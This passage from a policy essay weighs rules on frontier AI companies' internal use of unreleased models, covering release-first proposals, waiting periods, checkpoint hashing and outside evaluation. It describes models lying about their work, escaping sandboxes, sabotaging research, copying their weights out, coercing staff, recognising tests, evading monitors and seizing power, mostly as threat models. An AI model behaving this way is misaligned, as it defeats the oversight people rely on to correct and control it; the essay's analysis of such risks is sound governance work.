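
The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The first is modest, so the argument rests mainly on the subset claim.

The conclusion covers only the use of models to build their successors, so a lawyer at Anthropic could still summarise contracts with an unreleased model. Patel doesn't ask companies to release every model they train, or to release any model without safeguards. Anthropic could use Mythos for AI research once Fable, the version with more blocks, had been on public sale for long enough. The argument therefore supports making AI research wait for the public release, but not applying identical rules to staff and customers, who could have different versions.

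Patel also argues that internal use carries the higher stakes, because building a successor is the most dangerous thing these models will ever do. Patel compares a company that withholds a model from the public but lets it do AI research to an owner who thinks a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaves it at home with a baby. In *Dwarkesh on public model release*, a post on the forum LessWrong, AdamYedidia (2026) restates this as a rule that a company should take the lower-stakes risk before the higher-stakes one.

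The pit bull comparison works when the same fault causes both risks, since a dog that bites strangers may well bite the baby. A model that breaks into other companies' computers unprompted is like that dog. But a model that would teach anyone to make a pathogen, and otherwise behaves well, is more like morphine, which a hospital pharmacy can reasonably stock but would never leave on an open shelf, because the danger depends on who might take it.

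### Where the subset claim holds

Patel is right about a model's own misconduct. If a model lies about its work or breaks out of test environments, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026, the company has to fix this before selling the model or letting it write training code. Having fewer users does not help, because no user asked for the misconduct.

AI agents with wider permissions can do more damage if they misbehave. METR warned in January 2025 that agents inside a company could sabotage research, copy their own weights to outside computers, or persuade and coerce people into helping them. *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* compares internal use to work in a pathogen laboratory, where a germ can escape. Unlike a germ, a model might also help write the security code meant to contain it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered agents inside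 four developers and concluded that these agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations, though not highly robust ones.

Anthropic accepts part of this. Its spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and added that the company's responsibility "covers how we use models ourselves, not only what we release". This commits Anthropic to taking internal risks seriously, but leaves open whether internal use needs the same safeguards as release, or should wait until the model is released.

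### Where it fails

The subset claim is much weaker for defences against misuse by strangers. Before release, a company must make sure that determined users can't get an answer to a forbidden request by rewording it. A model that can be tricked this way might still be safe to use among a few hundred researchers who don't want to make a weapon.

Patel replies that the same monitors matter for both internal use and public release. If a company's monitors can't catch its model helping someone make a bioweapon, nobody should trust them to notice agents poisoning the training data for future models or leaving security holes in the sandboxes that will contain those models.

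Monitoring public use is a different job from monitoring internal use, however. A public monitor has to find a few dangerous conversations among billions, without blocking so many innocent biology questions that customers leave. A company has far fewer people to watch internally, and it can send a suspicious request to a human reviewer who knows the employee's project. But the threat in-house may be the model itself, which might have helped to write the monitor. A company could therefore do either job well and the other badly, so failure at the public job is a reason to check the internal monitors carefully but doesn't prove that they would fail.

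Release also involves work that has little to do with safety. Patel's list includes building user interfaces, dealing with lawyers and training the model to design slides. A rule that made AI research wait for release would make it wait for this work too. Patel welcomes the delay, but that reason for the rule doesn't depend on the subset claim.

A company that had solved every problem of release would still have more to do before a model could safely build its successor. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that automated research could compromise the chain of AI development in ways that are hard to notice and reverse. Patel agrees that such damage arises only inside the company, which is why the essay describes release as the easier test. But this also means that no release rule, however strict, covers the damage.

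### A comparison with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows why considering misuse and considering misconduct can lead to opposite conclusions. All the numbers in it are invented except the ratio of internal to external agent activity, which is based on a published estimate that Anthropic accounts for roughly a third of all Claude use. The estimate comes from a leaked letter by the investment firm Situational Awareness, which Patel cites in a passage quoted by AdamYedidia.

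Developers can estimate the risk of misuse by multiplying the number of users by the share who try to cause serious harm in a year, and by the chance that the safeguards fail. Suppose 1 in 100,000 people would try, whether they are customers or staff. Suppose also that the public version's safeguards fail once in 1,000 attempts, while the staff version has no safeguards.

The yearly risk from misconduct by agents is the number of actions they take, times the chance that an action is seriously harmful, times the share of harmful actions that nobody catches in time. Suppose wider permissions make each internal action ten times as likely to do serious harm, and the company catches 90% of harmful actions by customers' agents but only half of those by its own.

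| | Public release | Internal use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users | 1 billion | 5,000 |
| Share who try to cause harm | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chance that safeguards fail | 1 in 1,000 | 1 (no safeguards) |
| **Expected misuse incidents a year** | **10** | **0.05** |
| Agent actions | 20 billion | 10 billion |
| Chance that an action is seriously harmful | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 million |
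| Share not caught | 10% | 50% |
| **Expected misconduct incidents a year** | **2** | **50** |

With these numbers, release causes 200 times as much misuse as internal use, even though the staff version has no safeguards. Internal use causes 25 times as much misconduct as release does.

If a model always follows its instructions but can explain how to make a pathogen, only the misuse figures apply, and the company would be right to keep it in-house. If another model has no dangerous knowledge but sometimes breaks out of its sandbox, only the misconduct figures apply, and selling it with narrow permissions would be safer than running it without restrictions on the company's own systems. A rule that treats every model as either safe for both uses or safe for neither would be wrong about at least one of these models.

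Both results depend on the assumptions. Internal misuse would do as much harm as public misuse if 1 in 500 staff tried to cause harm, which seems far too many, or if each insider did 200 times as much damage as an outsider. The second is easier to imagine, because an insider might steal the weights and give a version without safeguards to thousands of people. The company's own agents would cause as many incidents as customers' agents if the company caught 98% of their harmful actions. If internal agents had only the same permissions and monitoring as customers' agents, they would cause one incident a year, half as many as customers' agents.

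The calculation also leaves out the risk that a model used in-house will pass its flaws to successors, a risk that public release doesn't carry. And it gives averages, but incidents would probably come in bursts because copies of one model share the same faults. A trick that gets one agent past a monitor may work for thousands of others that same week.

Holding internal use and public release to the same level of risk works better here than applying identical rules to both. Under identical rules, staff would use the model with the public filters, which could prevent at most 0.05 misuse incidents a year and would do little about the 50 cases of misconduct. A company aiming for the same level of risk would focus on permissions and monitoring instead.

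### Testing without safeguards

Developers object that some safety tests need a model without safeguards, and the usual reply is to exempt testing. But as Kwon and Casper note, companies also use versions without safeguards for research and development, so the exemption would have to depend on what staff are doing with the model rather than on which version they are using.

A stronger form of the objection is that everyday internal use is a safety test, as it was for Mythos Preview. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, gives this point some weight but says it would be better for companies to try models first in settings with lower stakes than AI research. For instance, a company could let staff draft documents with a new model for a month before using the model on training code. That would break a rule against all internal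 use before release, but not Patel's narrower rule.

OpenAI already varies its safeguards by stage. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published in November 2026, describes sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale for products. Varying safeguards is a sensible way to apply the same standard of risk at every stage, and a good argument against identical rules. But it doesn't show that the stages are equally safe, because OpenAI decides for itself how much protection each one needs.

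### A head start for defenders

Withholding a model from the public can give defenders time to prepare, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing. A rule allowing a developer to use a model internally only after its public release would have prevented Anthropic's own staff from using the model for this defensive work.

The AI Futures post considers an extreme version, in which companies keep their public models behind the frontier and give defenders as large a lead as possible. It concludes that this might be the best strategy against misuse in the near to medium term, but that it would be expensive and require great discipline. If a much stronger model then suddenly reached the public, society would be less prepared than if public models had improved gradually.

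Two debaters disagree about those small steps in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*. One argues that weak models should spread early, so that people build an "immune system" before they meet strong ones. Ajeya Cotra replies that this assumes defence will beat attack as long as defenders get practice. The assumption is more plausible for software, where a company can send every customer a fix, than for disease. *Beware delaying public deployment* also predicts that attackers will have a greater advantage in biology. It adds that refusing dangerous biology questions does less harm to defenders than refusing hacking questions, since security specialists need to ask many of the same questions as attackers.

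Giving defenders a head start is a good reason for limited release and for letting a company's security team use a model early, but a poor reason for letting the same model do AI research, which doesn't protect anyone's software. Applying the same risk standard to internal use and public release could allow the security work while forbidding the research.

### Accountable staff, unaccountable agents

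A developer can dismiss employees who misuse a model or report them to the police. This justifies giving a staff biologist answers that an anonymous customer would not get. Hospitals and police forces also trust trained people with dangerous things.

METR objects that employees might misuse a model for ideological or practical reasons, and that society probably does not want a few people deciding in secret how to use very powerful systems. A company is unlikely to discipline an employee who alters a model on the chief executive's orders. Kwon and Casper add that someone with the right permissions could accidentally give an internal system a harmful goal by writing its instructions badly.

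Accountability also does little to restrain agents. A company can discipline the engineer who started an agent, but the threat works only if the engineer can foresee what the agent will do, so it is a weak safeguard when one person supervises hundreds of agents overnight. Staff accountability is therefore a reason for fewer misuse filters inside the company, but hardly a reason for weaker controls on agents. Applying the same standard of risk to internal use and public release, rather than identical rules, can allow for this difference.

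### Rivals and China

If American companies must wait before using their best models, competitors that don't wait may catch up. Amodei opposes a pause partly for this reason, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But he now also believes that the field must slow down enough to be safe. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei answers worries about China by arguing that the United States can restrain Chinese developers in other ways and that its lead is large enough for reasonable precautions.

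Eli Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than America's lead over China. He concludes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a response from the AI Futures Project, that the United States probably needs an agreement with China. He and Amodei disagree mainly about how much time safety requires, and less about whether China is a constraint. Amodei's answer is persuasive for a delay of a few months, but it would not justify a delay of several years.

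Competition between American companies is easier to deal with, because a law can bind them all. A voluntary delay puts a company at a disadvantage against competitors that don't delay, which is a good argument for making the delay compulsory.

Patel's rule raises a different problem, because releasing a model first would give rivals access to it. They could use it in their own research or train their models on its answers (distillation). *Beware delaying public deployment* calls faster AI research elsewhere "plausibly the biggest downside" of public release, but concludes that the benefits are greater. Patel suggests that public versions could refuse to do advanced AI research.

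Making the public version refuse AI research would help, but months of public use would then reveal little about how the model behaves when it does AI research, which is the use in question. It also wouldn't stop distillation, since a rival can learn a great deal from ordinary answers about programming or mathematics. The worry about rivals therefore counts more against equal timing than against an equal standard of risk, because an equal standard doesn't require a company to release anything.

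### Trade secrets

A public report on internal use could show competitors how a company does its research. Anthropic gave this reason for redacting parts of METR's study of its research speed. Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, sounds sceptical, and notes that Anthropic was about to go public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. A company in that position has other reasons to control what outsiders read about it. But the stated reason is also plausible, because a description of how AI doubled a company's pace would be valuable to anyone trying to do the same.

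METR accepts that openness can conflict with security, and that hiding a model's existence gives it some protection against theft. But it says companies can still publish how they make decisions, which dangerous abilities they have found and what they do about them, without publishing everything about the model. Details too sensitive for the public can go to inspectors who have agreed to keep them secret. By March 2026, four developers had shown METR their strongest internal models on these terms.

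Identical rules would require a full public system card for every internal model. Trade secrets are a reason not to require that, but they don't justify exempting internal models from testing or inspection.

### Strict outside, loose inside

Rules that cover only release can themselves cause harm. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that delaying public release may make everyone less safe unless companies also slow development and internal use. It was published when Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public for four months.

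In this argument, a company uses an unreleased model to build a more capable one, and the first model's aims help determine the second's. After several rounds, the company has a model that could seize power if released. A safety check before release may then come too late, because the model may be able to cheat on the check or escape, and commercial pressure to release it will be strong. The best time to intervene was several models earlier, when the company first let a model do AI research.

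A long delay in public release would keep the newest models hidden and under the control of a few people. That could help a small group take power with an obedient AI, or help a disobedient AI take power for itself. The post tentatively recommends against delaying release unless companies also delay internal use.

Patel expects the gap to grow even without new rules, because preparing a model for customers takes effort that a company could spend on research, and each release that threatens more jobs may provoke the public or the government. He also thinks the reward for being first to build superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly everything, would be far larger than the income from a few more months of sales. Stix and colleagues likewise warned in 2025 that companies might reduce outside access to gain a competitive advantage. The estimate in the leaked letter Patel cites,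 that Anthropic's own share of Claude use was below 10% in the first half of 2026, is consistent with this account. But a single estimate for one company is weak evidence of a lasting trend, and Anthropic still cared enough about customers to release several models that year.

Some Anthropic and OpenAI staff and outside researchers see a permanent gap between internal and public models as a solution. According to Mills, they would keep the strongest models in-house and offer outsiders products for fields such as science and business. Outsiders would get some of the benefits but could not examine the underlying models. *Beware delaying public deployment* guesses that even a limited release to selected partners loses most of the benefits of a public one.

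Delaying release does reduce some dangers. According to the post, it helps against misuse in the near term, has unclear effects over a few years and is probably harmful after that. Release rules may also be a first step towards internal ones. The post criticises California's law for delaying releases, but that law already covers some internal use, and a transparency report is unlikely to hold up a release for long.

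The concern about concentrated power supports equal timing more clearly than any other argument here, because only timing determines how far the public lags behind. But it isn't strictly an argument for more restrictions, since a government could also narrow the gap by making release easier. Someone who fears bioweapons more than concentrated power should be wary of that. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, favors more restrictions instead. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, wants safeguards to cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors" as well as releases.

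### What outsiders find, and what nobody can undo

Kwon and Casper observe that companies often make real improvements after outsiders criticise a released model. Patel hopes that a period of public use would show whether a model is safe enough to build its successor.

AdamYedidia found most of the essay convincing but doubts this part, with good reason. A billion people asking for recipes and computer code would find many faults, but few of them would give the model the permissions it has inside the company. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* suggests that a model might pursue ambitious aims only when it is clearly working in the real world with much greater resources, such as large amounts of computing power. Such aims could be too rare for an audit to find, and a public release could miss them for the same reason. If the model causes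 trouble after release, the company learns that it should not use the model for research, but it learns much less if there is no trouble.

The objection to relying on the public is that some harm is permanent. Withdrawing a model does not eliminate a pathogen that someone has already made with its help. METR points out that a company can still fairly easily reverse a release through its own servers, because switching off access prevents further misuse. Training a model is harder to reverse, because thieves can steal the weights even if nobody is using them. A ban on release or internal use would not protect the weights from theft.

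Internal use also has lasting effects. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a released model can withdraw it that afternoon, but if the model was used in-house for two months to prepare training data, the company also has to work out which later models were trained on that data, and may have to retrain them.

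## What restrictions on internal use have been proposed, and how would they work?

Most of the restrictions proposed in autumn 2026 would let staff use a new model for ordinary work but limit its use in building a successor. Some would make the developer wait a fixed time before using it that way, and others would make it release the model first. Anthropic has adopted a short wait, and its chief executive wants a law imposing a longer one on every frontier developer.

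### Amodei's five principles

The essay that Amodei published on 30 November 2026 outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier. It has five parts:

1. A company would assess a frontier model's risks when it starts training the model and again when it starts using it internally. It would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would test the model. The government could block its training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
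3. Embedded evaluators would check the company's safety practices from inside.
4. A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
5. An agency could stop companies from training or using models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

In *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) points out that the second and fifth parts together come close to requiring a licence to train. Lifland supports giving the government this power but expects its decisions to be contested, because the science of risk assessment is still poor.

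The wait in the fourth part is the most specific proposal. Amodei would bar a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" from improving future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could make the wait much longer. He wants to draw a line within recursive self-improvement, which he says covers a wide range of activities. At one end, companies have for years used models to speed up calculations on their chips and to write code that filters data, which he considers unremarkable. At the other, a model might build its successor without any human involvement or understanding.

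### Anthropic's own steps

Anthropic will initially wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it in research meant to make future models more capable, according to a passage quoted by Häggström (2026) in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. It can use the model for safety and security work immediately. The wait is longer than the 24-hour hold on Mythos Preview in February, but it restricts much less use, since that hold kept the model from nearly all staff.

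Anthropic also delayed pre-training its next model, from November to January at the earliest. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic mainly wanted time to secure its model weights and improve its alignment work. The delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if the company was not satisfied by January.

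Anthropic has also postponed full internal use of one frontier model. It has paused general release of new models until its filters against misuse improve, according to Parekh's *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). Amodei describes the voluntary steps as experiments, so Anthropic could extend or drop them.

### Fingerprints and a nine-month lag

A stricter waiting period would cover nearly all internal use. In the forum post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that a developer file a hash of each checkpoint with an outside auditor. A hash is a short code computed from the model's weights. Changing even one weight produces a different code, so the auditor can later confirm which checkpoint staff are using without having a copy of the model.

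Staff could then use the checkpoint only for safety testing until the wait was over. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems take longer to appear, such as those that arise when many agents work together or one agent works for a long time. The rule would apply only once a checkpoint in a model family was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait.

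The developer could keep training the checkpoint during the wait. annawang considered blocking further training too, but rejected the idea because developers would then save fewer checkpoints for testing. Research ideas would also pile up during the wait, and the developer could apply them all at once afterwards.

The AI Futures Project has discussed a much longer delay that would apply only to AI research. Only models "trained at least 9 months ago" could conduct or assist that research (quoted by annawang). In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland (Lifland's username) and romeo (2026) describe a variant that would allow a newer model if it was no more capable than what the company had trained nine months earlier. They also describe a freeze, which would permanently bar models above a chosen capability level from AI research.

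Their main alternative is a cap on the share of a company's computing power that goes to making models more capable. They consider the cap about as good as a lag or slightly better, and would ideally use both, because a cap slows research immediately while a lag has more lasting effects. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap because, in Parekh's summary, thresholds reward a company for making its models safer.

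### Releasing the model first

Patel's amendment to Amodei's proposed waiting period would bar developers from using a model to help build its successor until the model had been on public release for at least 90 days.

Brinton would drop the 90 days and let companies use any publicly released model for their research. Brinton concedes that this would not slow AI development enough by itself, but argues that the rule is clear, would not badly hurt the companies' revenue and would preserve America's lead over China.

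Some supporters of release-first rules also support long waits. *Beware delaying public deployment*, from the same AI Futures Project that discussed the nine-month lag, says in a footnote that the best policy for models that can nearly or fully automate internal research is to release them publicly before using them for that research.

### A model finished on 1 March

Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March 2027. The model is more capable than any earlier model, so every rule applies. The company files the hash the same day, passes every required assessment immediately and has the model ready for public release six weeks later, on 12 April.

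| Rule | Staff can use it for ordinary work | It can help build a successor | The public gets it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rule | 1 March | 1 March | 12 April |
| Anthropic's steps | 1 March | 15 March | No date while the pause lasts |
| Amodei's proposed law | 1 March | 30 April to 30 May | 12 April |
| annawang, 10 days | 11 March | 11 March | 12 April |
| annawang, 90 days | 30 May | 30 May | 12 April |
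| Brinton | 1 March | 12 April | 12 April |
| Patel | 1 March | 11 July | 12 April |
| Nine-month lag | 1 March | 1 December | 12 April |

The company could still train a successor during these waits. It could start on 2 March with help from an older model, and it would lose only the extra speed that the new model offers.

With no rule, the company's researchers have the model for six weeks before anyone outside does. Under Amodei's law, the public in this example would get the model at least 18 days before it could help build a successor, but only if the company chose to release it. If the company kept the model in-house, as Anthropic did with Model 2, the wait would still end by 30 May and research would go ahead with a model that no outsider could use. The nine-month lag has the same weakness. Only Patel's and Brinton's rules would keep an unreleased model out of AI research for good.

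Neither would close the gap completely, because staff could still use an unreleased model for other work, such as planning the company's strategy. Someone worried about concentrated power would therefore want a broader rule. annawang's rule is broader, but it doesn't block release. With a 90-day wait, customers could start using a model on 12 April that the company's own employees could use only for testing until 30 May. In practice, a developer would probably delay the release or ask for an exemption.

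Anthropic's current policy widens the gap that Patel objects to. After two weeks, Anthropic can start using a new model to speed up research, while the public waits for an unspecified improvement in the filters. The release pause may well be right for a model that strangers could misuse, and the delay to pre-training also slows the next model. But to avoid widening the gap, Anthropic would have to keep the new model out of capability research until the release pause ended.

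Patel's rule would give the company a reason to release early, because releasing a day sooner would let it start successor work a day sooner. If it released the model on 1 March, it could start that work on 30 May, the same date as under Amodei's longest initial wait. This incentive would shrink the gap, but it would also tempt the company to rush its safeguards.

A release-first rule would also give the government more power over internal use. *Beware delaying public deployment* notes that in 2026 the US government delayed Claude Fable with export controls and restricted the public release of GPT-5.6. Under Patel's or Brinton's rule, an order like that would stop a company's research with the model as well as its sales.

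### How much time a wait would buy

A company that has to wait before using a new model internally loses much less research time than the length of the wait, because its researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose the new model would let them work 20% faster. In 60 days with the old model, they would do work that would have taken 50 days with the new one, so they would lose 10 days. If the new model doubled their speed, they would lose 30. These losses add up over several generations of models, and each subsequent model also arrives later than it otherwise would.

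Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These figures are the middle values of wide ranges and rest on the generous assumptions that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. If Anthropic kept up its 14-day wait, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

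Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. In September, Amodei had written that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposed waits would not add that much time. Their estimate agrees with Lifland's largely because both come from the same simulation, which models a kind of automated research that nobody has yet observed. Still, the simple arithmetic above gives a similar result. A wait of two or three months would slow a company modestly, unless the agency later made it much longer.

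Lotz quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay to pre-training "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's simulation estimates that this delayed dangerous capabilities by two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Both could be right, since Anthropic might lose its lead over OpenAI in six weeks without much change to when some company builds a dangerous model. The break also gave Anthropic time for its security work, a benefit the simulated delay doesn't measure.

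### What counts as research

Any rule that exempts safety testing gives companies a reason to describe their research as safety testing. They can do this without lying, because the same work can serve both safety and model development. Suppose engineers give a new model 10,000 programming tasks to see how often it cheats. The model's best answers would also make good training data for its successor. An AI agent that builds a better monitor might also discover a way to make training more stable.

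Amodei's wait would ban using the model for a particular purpose, so an inspector would have to find out what each task was for. annawang's rule would be easier to enforce because the records should show only tests during the wait, and an auditor could readily spot a team using the model to write ordinary code. Under either rule, a company could still benefit from what it learned in the tests. A law could also ban companies from training other models on the outputs of safety tests until the wait is over, though researchers would still remember what they had learned.

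A different problem with release-first rules is defining what counts as a release. Patel accepts that Fable could stand in for Mythos, although Fable has more blocks. A company might go further and sell a version so limited or expensive that hardly anyone used it. The law would need a minimum number of users or a limit on how much weaker the public version could be. It would also have to specify whether the 90 days keep running if the company withdraws the model, as Anthropic did for a time with Fable.

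### What counts as a new model

Amodei's "significantly greater capabilities" and annawang's "substantially more capable" both need a measure and a model to compare against, and these choices could decide whether a rule applies. If the law required a wait for any gain of five points or more on Anthropic's capability index, Model 4 would have to wait if compared with Mythos 5.1, which scored about six points lower, but not if compared with Opus 5.5, which scored about four points lower. Anthropic's own policy is similarly ambiguous, because a model could be more capable than any the company had built and still be weaker than one of OpenAI's.

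Changes too small to trigger a new disclosure under the state laws could also be too small to trigger a waiting period. Suppose a three-point gain in a model's score triggers a wait, and the company saves a checkpoint each time the score rises by one point. If regulators compare each checkpoint with the previous one, the company never has to wait. annawang avoids this by comparing each checkpoint with the last model that completed a wait, so the third checkpoint would bring the whole model family under the rule. The developer would still make the first judgement about whether the family is exempt, but would face a penalty if it wrongly claimed an exemption.

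The starting date matters just as much. If a 90-day wait started with the first checkpoint, and the company had saved a rough one on 1 December, the wait would end on 1 March, the day the finished model was ready. Filing a hash for every checkpoint prevents this, because the finished model has its own hash and its own wait. A company could still file a checkpoint every day. After the first wait, staff would get a new checkpoint each day, which would be 10 or 90 days old, depending on the length of the wait.

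A fixed testing period before staff rely on a checkpoint would be useful because testers would always have time to look for problems. But testing dozens of checkpoints at once would be expensive, and a company might test most of them only lightly.

The nine-month lag avoids most arguments about capability, because a company can prove when it trained a model more easily than it can prove how capable the model is. However, staff could give an old model new tools or train it a little further, and the law would have to define when such changes make it a new model.

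### Emergencies and rivals

annawang allows for an emergency in which a harmful model is already causing damage and the developer has just trained a corrected version that could stop it. The auditor could let staff use that one checkpoint early, only for that incident, and a standards body or legislature would soon confirm or revoke the decision. A company whose own agents had broken into another business might need this within hours.

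Rules that restrict only AI research have less need for such an exception, because security staff could use the new model from the first day. This makes the rules less burdensome, but they do nothing to stop an agent from causing an accident during ordinary work in its first week of use.

Competitors are harder to deal with. Anthropic's 14-day wait binds only Anthropic, and Häggström criticises Amodei for refusing to adopt the longer wait unless competitors do too. A federal law would bind American companies but not Chinese ones. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. By Lifland's estimates, a wait of 60 to 90 days would fit within that lead. A nine-month wait would put much more of the lead at risk, although Chinese companies would gain less than nine months because American research would continue with older models.

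Release-first rules also leave a loophole between American companies. Patel's wording delays the use of a model to help build "its successor". Read literally, this would let a competitor use the new model in its own research from 12 April, three months before the company that built it could. A law could close the loophole by covering every frontier developer's use of the model, but an agency would have trouble enforcing that abroad.

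### Reactions to Amodei's plan

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep out competitors. The charge is weak against the waiting period, which burdens the company with the best new model most and doesn't burden a start-up far behind the frontier. It is stronger against the power to block training, because a newcomer approaching the frontier would need approval from an agency that would probably depend on the established companies for much of its expertise.

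Other critics think the plan restricts the industry too little. Häggström compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop, whereas Amodei proposes going slightly slower. Häggström calculates that if Anthropic is six model generations away from disaster, its 14-day waits would delay the disaster by at most 84 days in total. That figure assumes all progress stops during each wait, so it is higher than Gould and Bostock's 37 days. Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible, to allow time for an agreement with China. He still welcomes the waiting period, including Anthropic's short version, partly as practice for longer ones.

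Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already objected to Amodei's first essay, in September, on the grounds that the industry cannot restrain itself. Karpf observed that Amodei was worried about the race but not enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. Karpf also argued that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, which the outside monitors Amodei then proposed could not. The November plan partly answers this by letting the government block a model, but for now no such penalties back Anthropic's own steps.

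OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay hours after Amodei's, calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would raise these limits only as safeguards were shown to work. Parekh notes that they proposed no waiting period, government role or means of enforcement. Twelve days earlier, Leicht (2026) had warned in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what "pacing" AI would mean in practice, and that without a worked-out method policymakers would turn to a flawed one.

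Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with that law. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both positions, which conflict with the Trump administration's push for a single federal law. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill. The bill would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto.

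## Who can check what happens inside a developer?

A rule that keeps a new model out of AI research works only if someone outside the company can find out what its staff and agents do with the model. Until 2026, outside evaluators had little chance to find this out. Most of them tested models shortly before release through an API, which lets a program send requests to a model and receive its answers. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting a few evaluators work inside their offices.

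### What outside tests miss

An evaluator using an API can find out whether a model is able to break into a server. But the API does not show which servers the company's own agents can reach, whether anyone monitors those agents, or what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm. Two companies could get the same test results while one ran its agents far more recklessly than the other.

Tests of a finished model also come too late to prevent harm during internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face intrusion, which happened much earlier in development. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use.

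A developer could build a copy of its internal systems for outsiders to examine. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the think tank GovAI, warns that the copy would be hard to keep accurate because staff constantly change the models, tools and permissions. Evaluators would also struggle to confirm that it matched the original. The paper mentions a flaw in Anthropic's monitoring that METR found while working inside the company. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

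### Reports to governments and the public

The least intrusive check is a report the company writes about itself, like the confidential summaries California already requires. Maheshwari and colleagues propose a single report format that would satisfy California, New York and the EU's Code of Practice. The report would generally cover only the most capable or riskiest internal model, and most of the evidence about insider threats would go to regulators in confidence.

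*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, groups the useful information into four categories: a model's capabilities, how the company uses it, the safety measures around it, and governance, including who makes decisions about it.

The risk of publishing depends on the type of information. From test scores for an unreleased model, rivals could learn how far ahead the company is, and thieves could learn what is worth stealing. An account of how researchers use the model could help competitors speed up their own work. Details of safety measures could help an attacker, or a later model trained on those details, get around the measures. Governance information is probably the safest to publish, since an attacker gains little from knowing who can halt a project. But critics and courts can use published procedures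 against a company that breaks them.

The ICML paper's framework is meant for both public documents and private reports to regulators. For example, a company could publish how it makes decisions and send the details of its monitors only to the state. In either case, the company selects the evidence. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, by Singer and colleagues, uses its title to describe California's approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and public bodies check their claims. The state therefore needs people who can compare a report with what happens inside the company.

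### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page document asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of checks:

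1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and the company ensures that its models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

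The accord's controls apply during training, so they cover models that no customer has used, but the accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories accepted, however, that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

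### Internal audit

The accord's second layer resembles internal audit, a standard function in banks and listed companies. Internal auditors check whether a company's controls work. They report to the board, so the managers they criticise can't simply suppress their findings.

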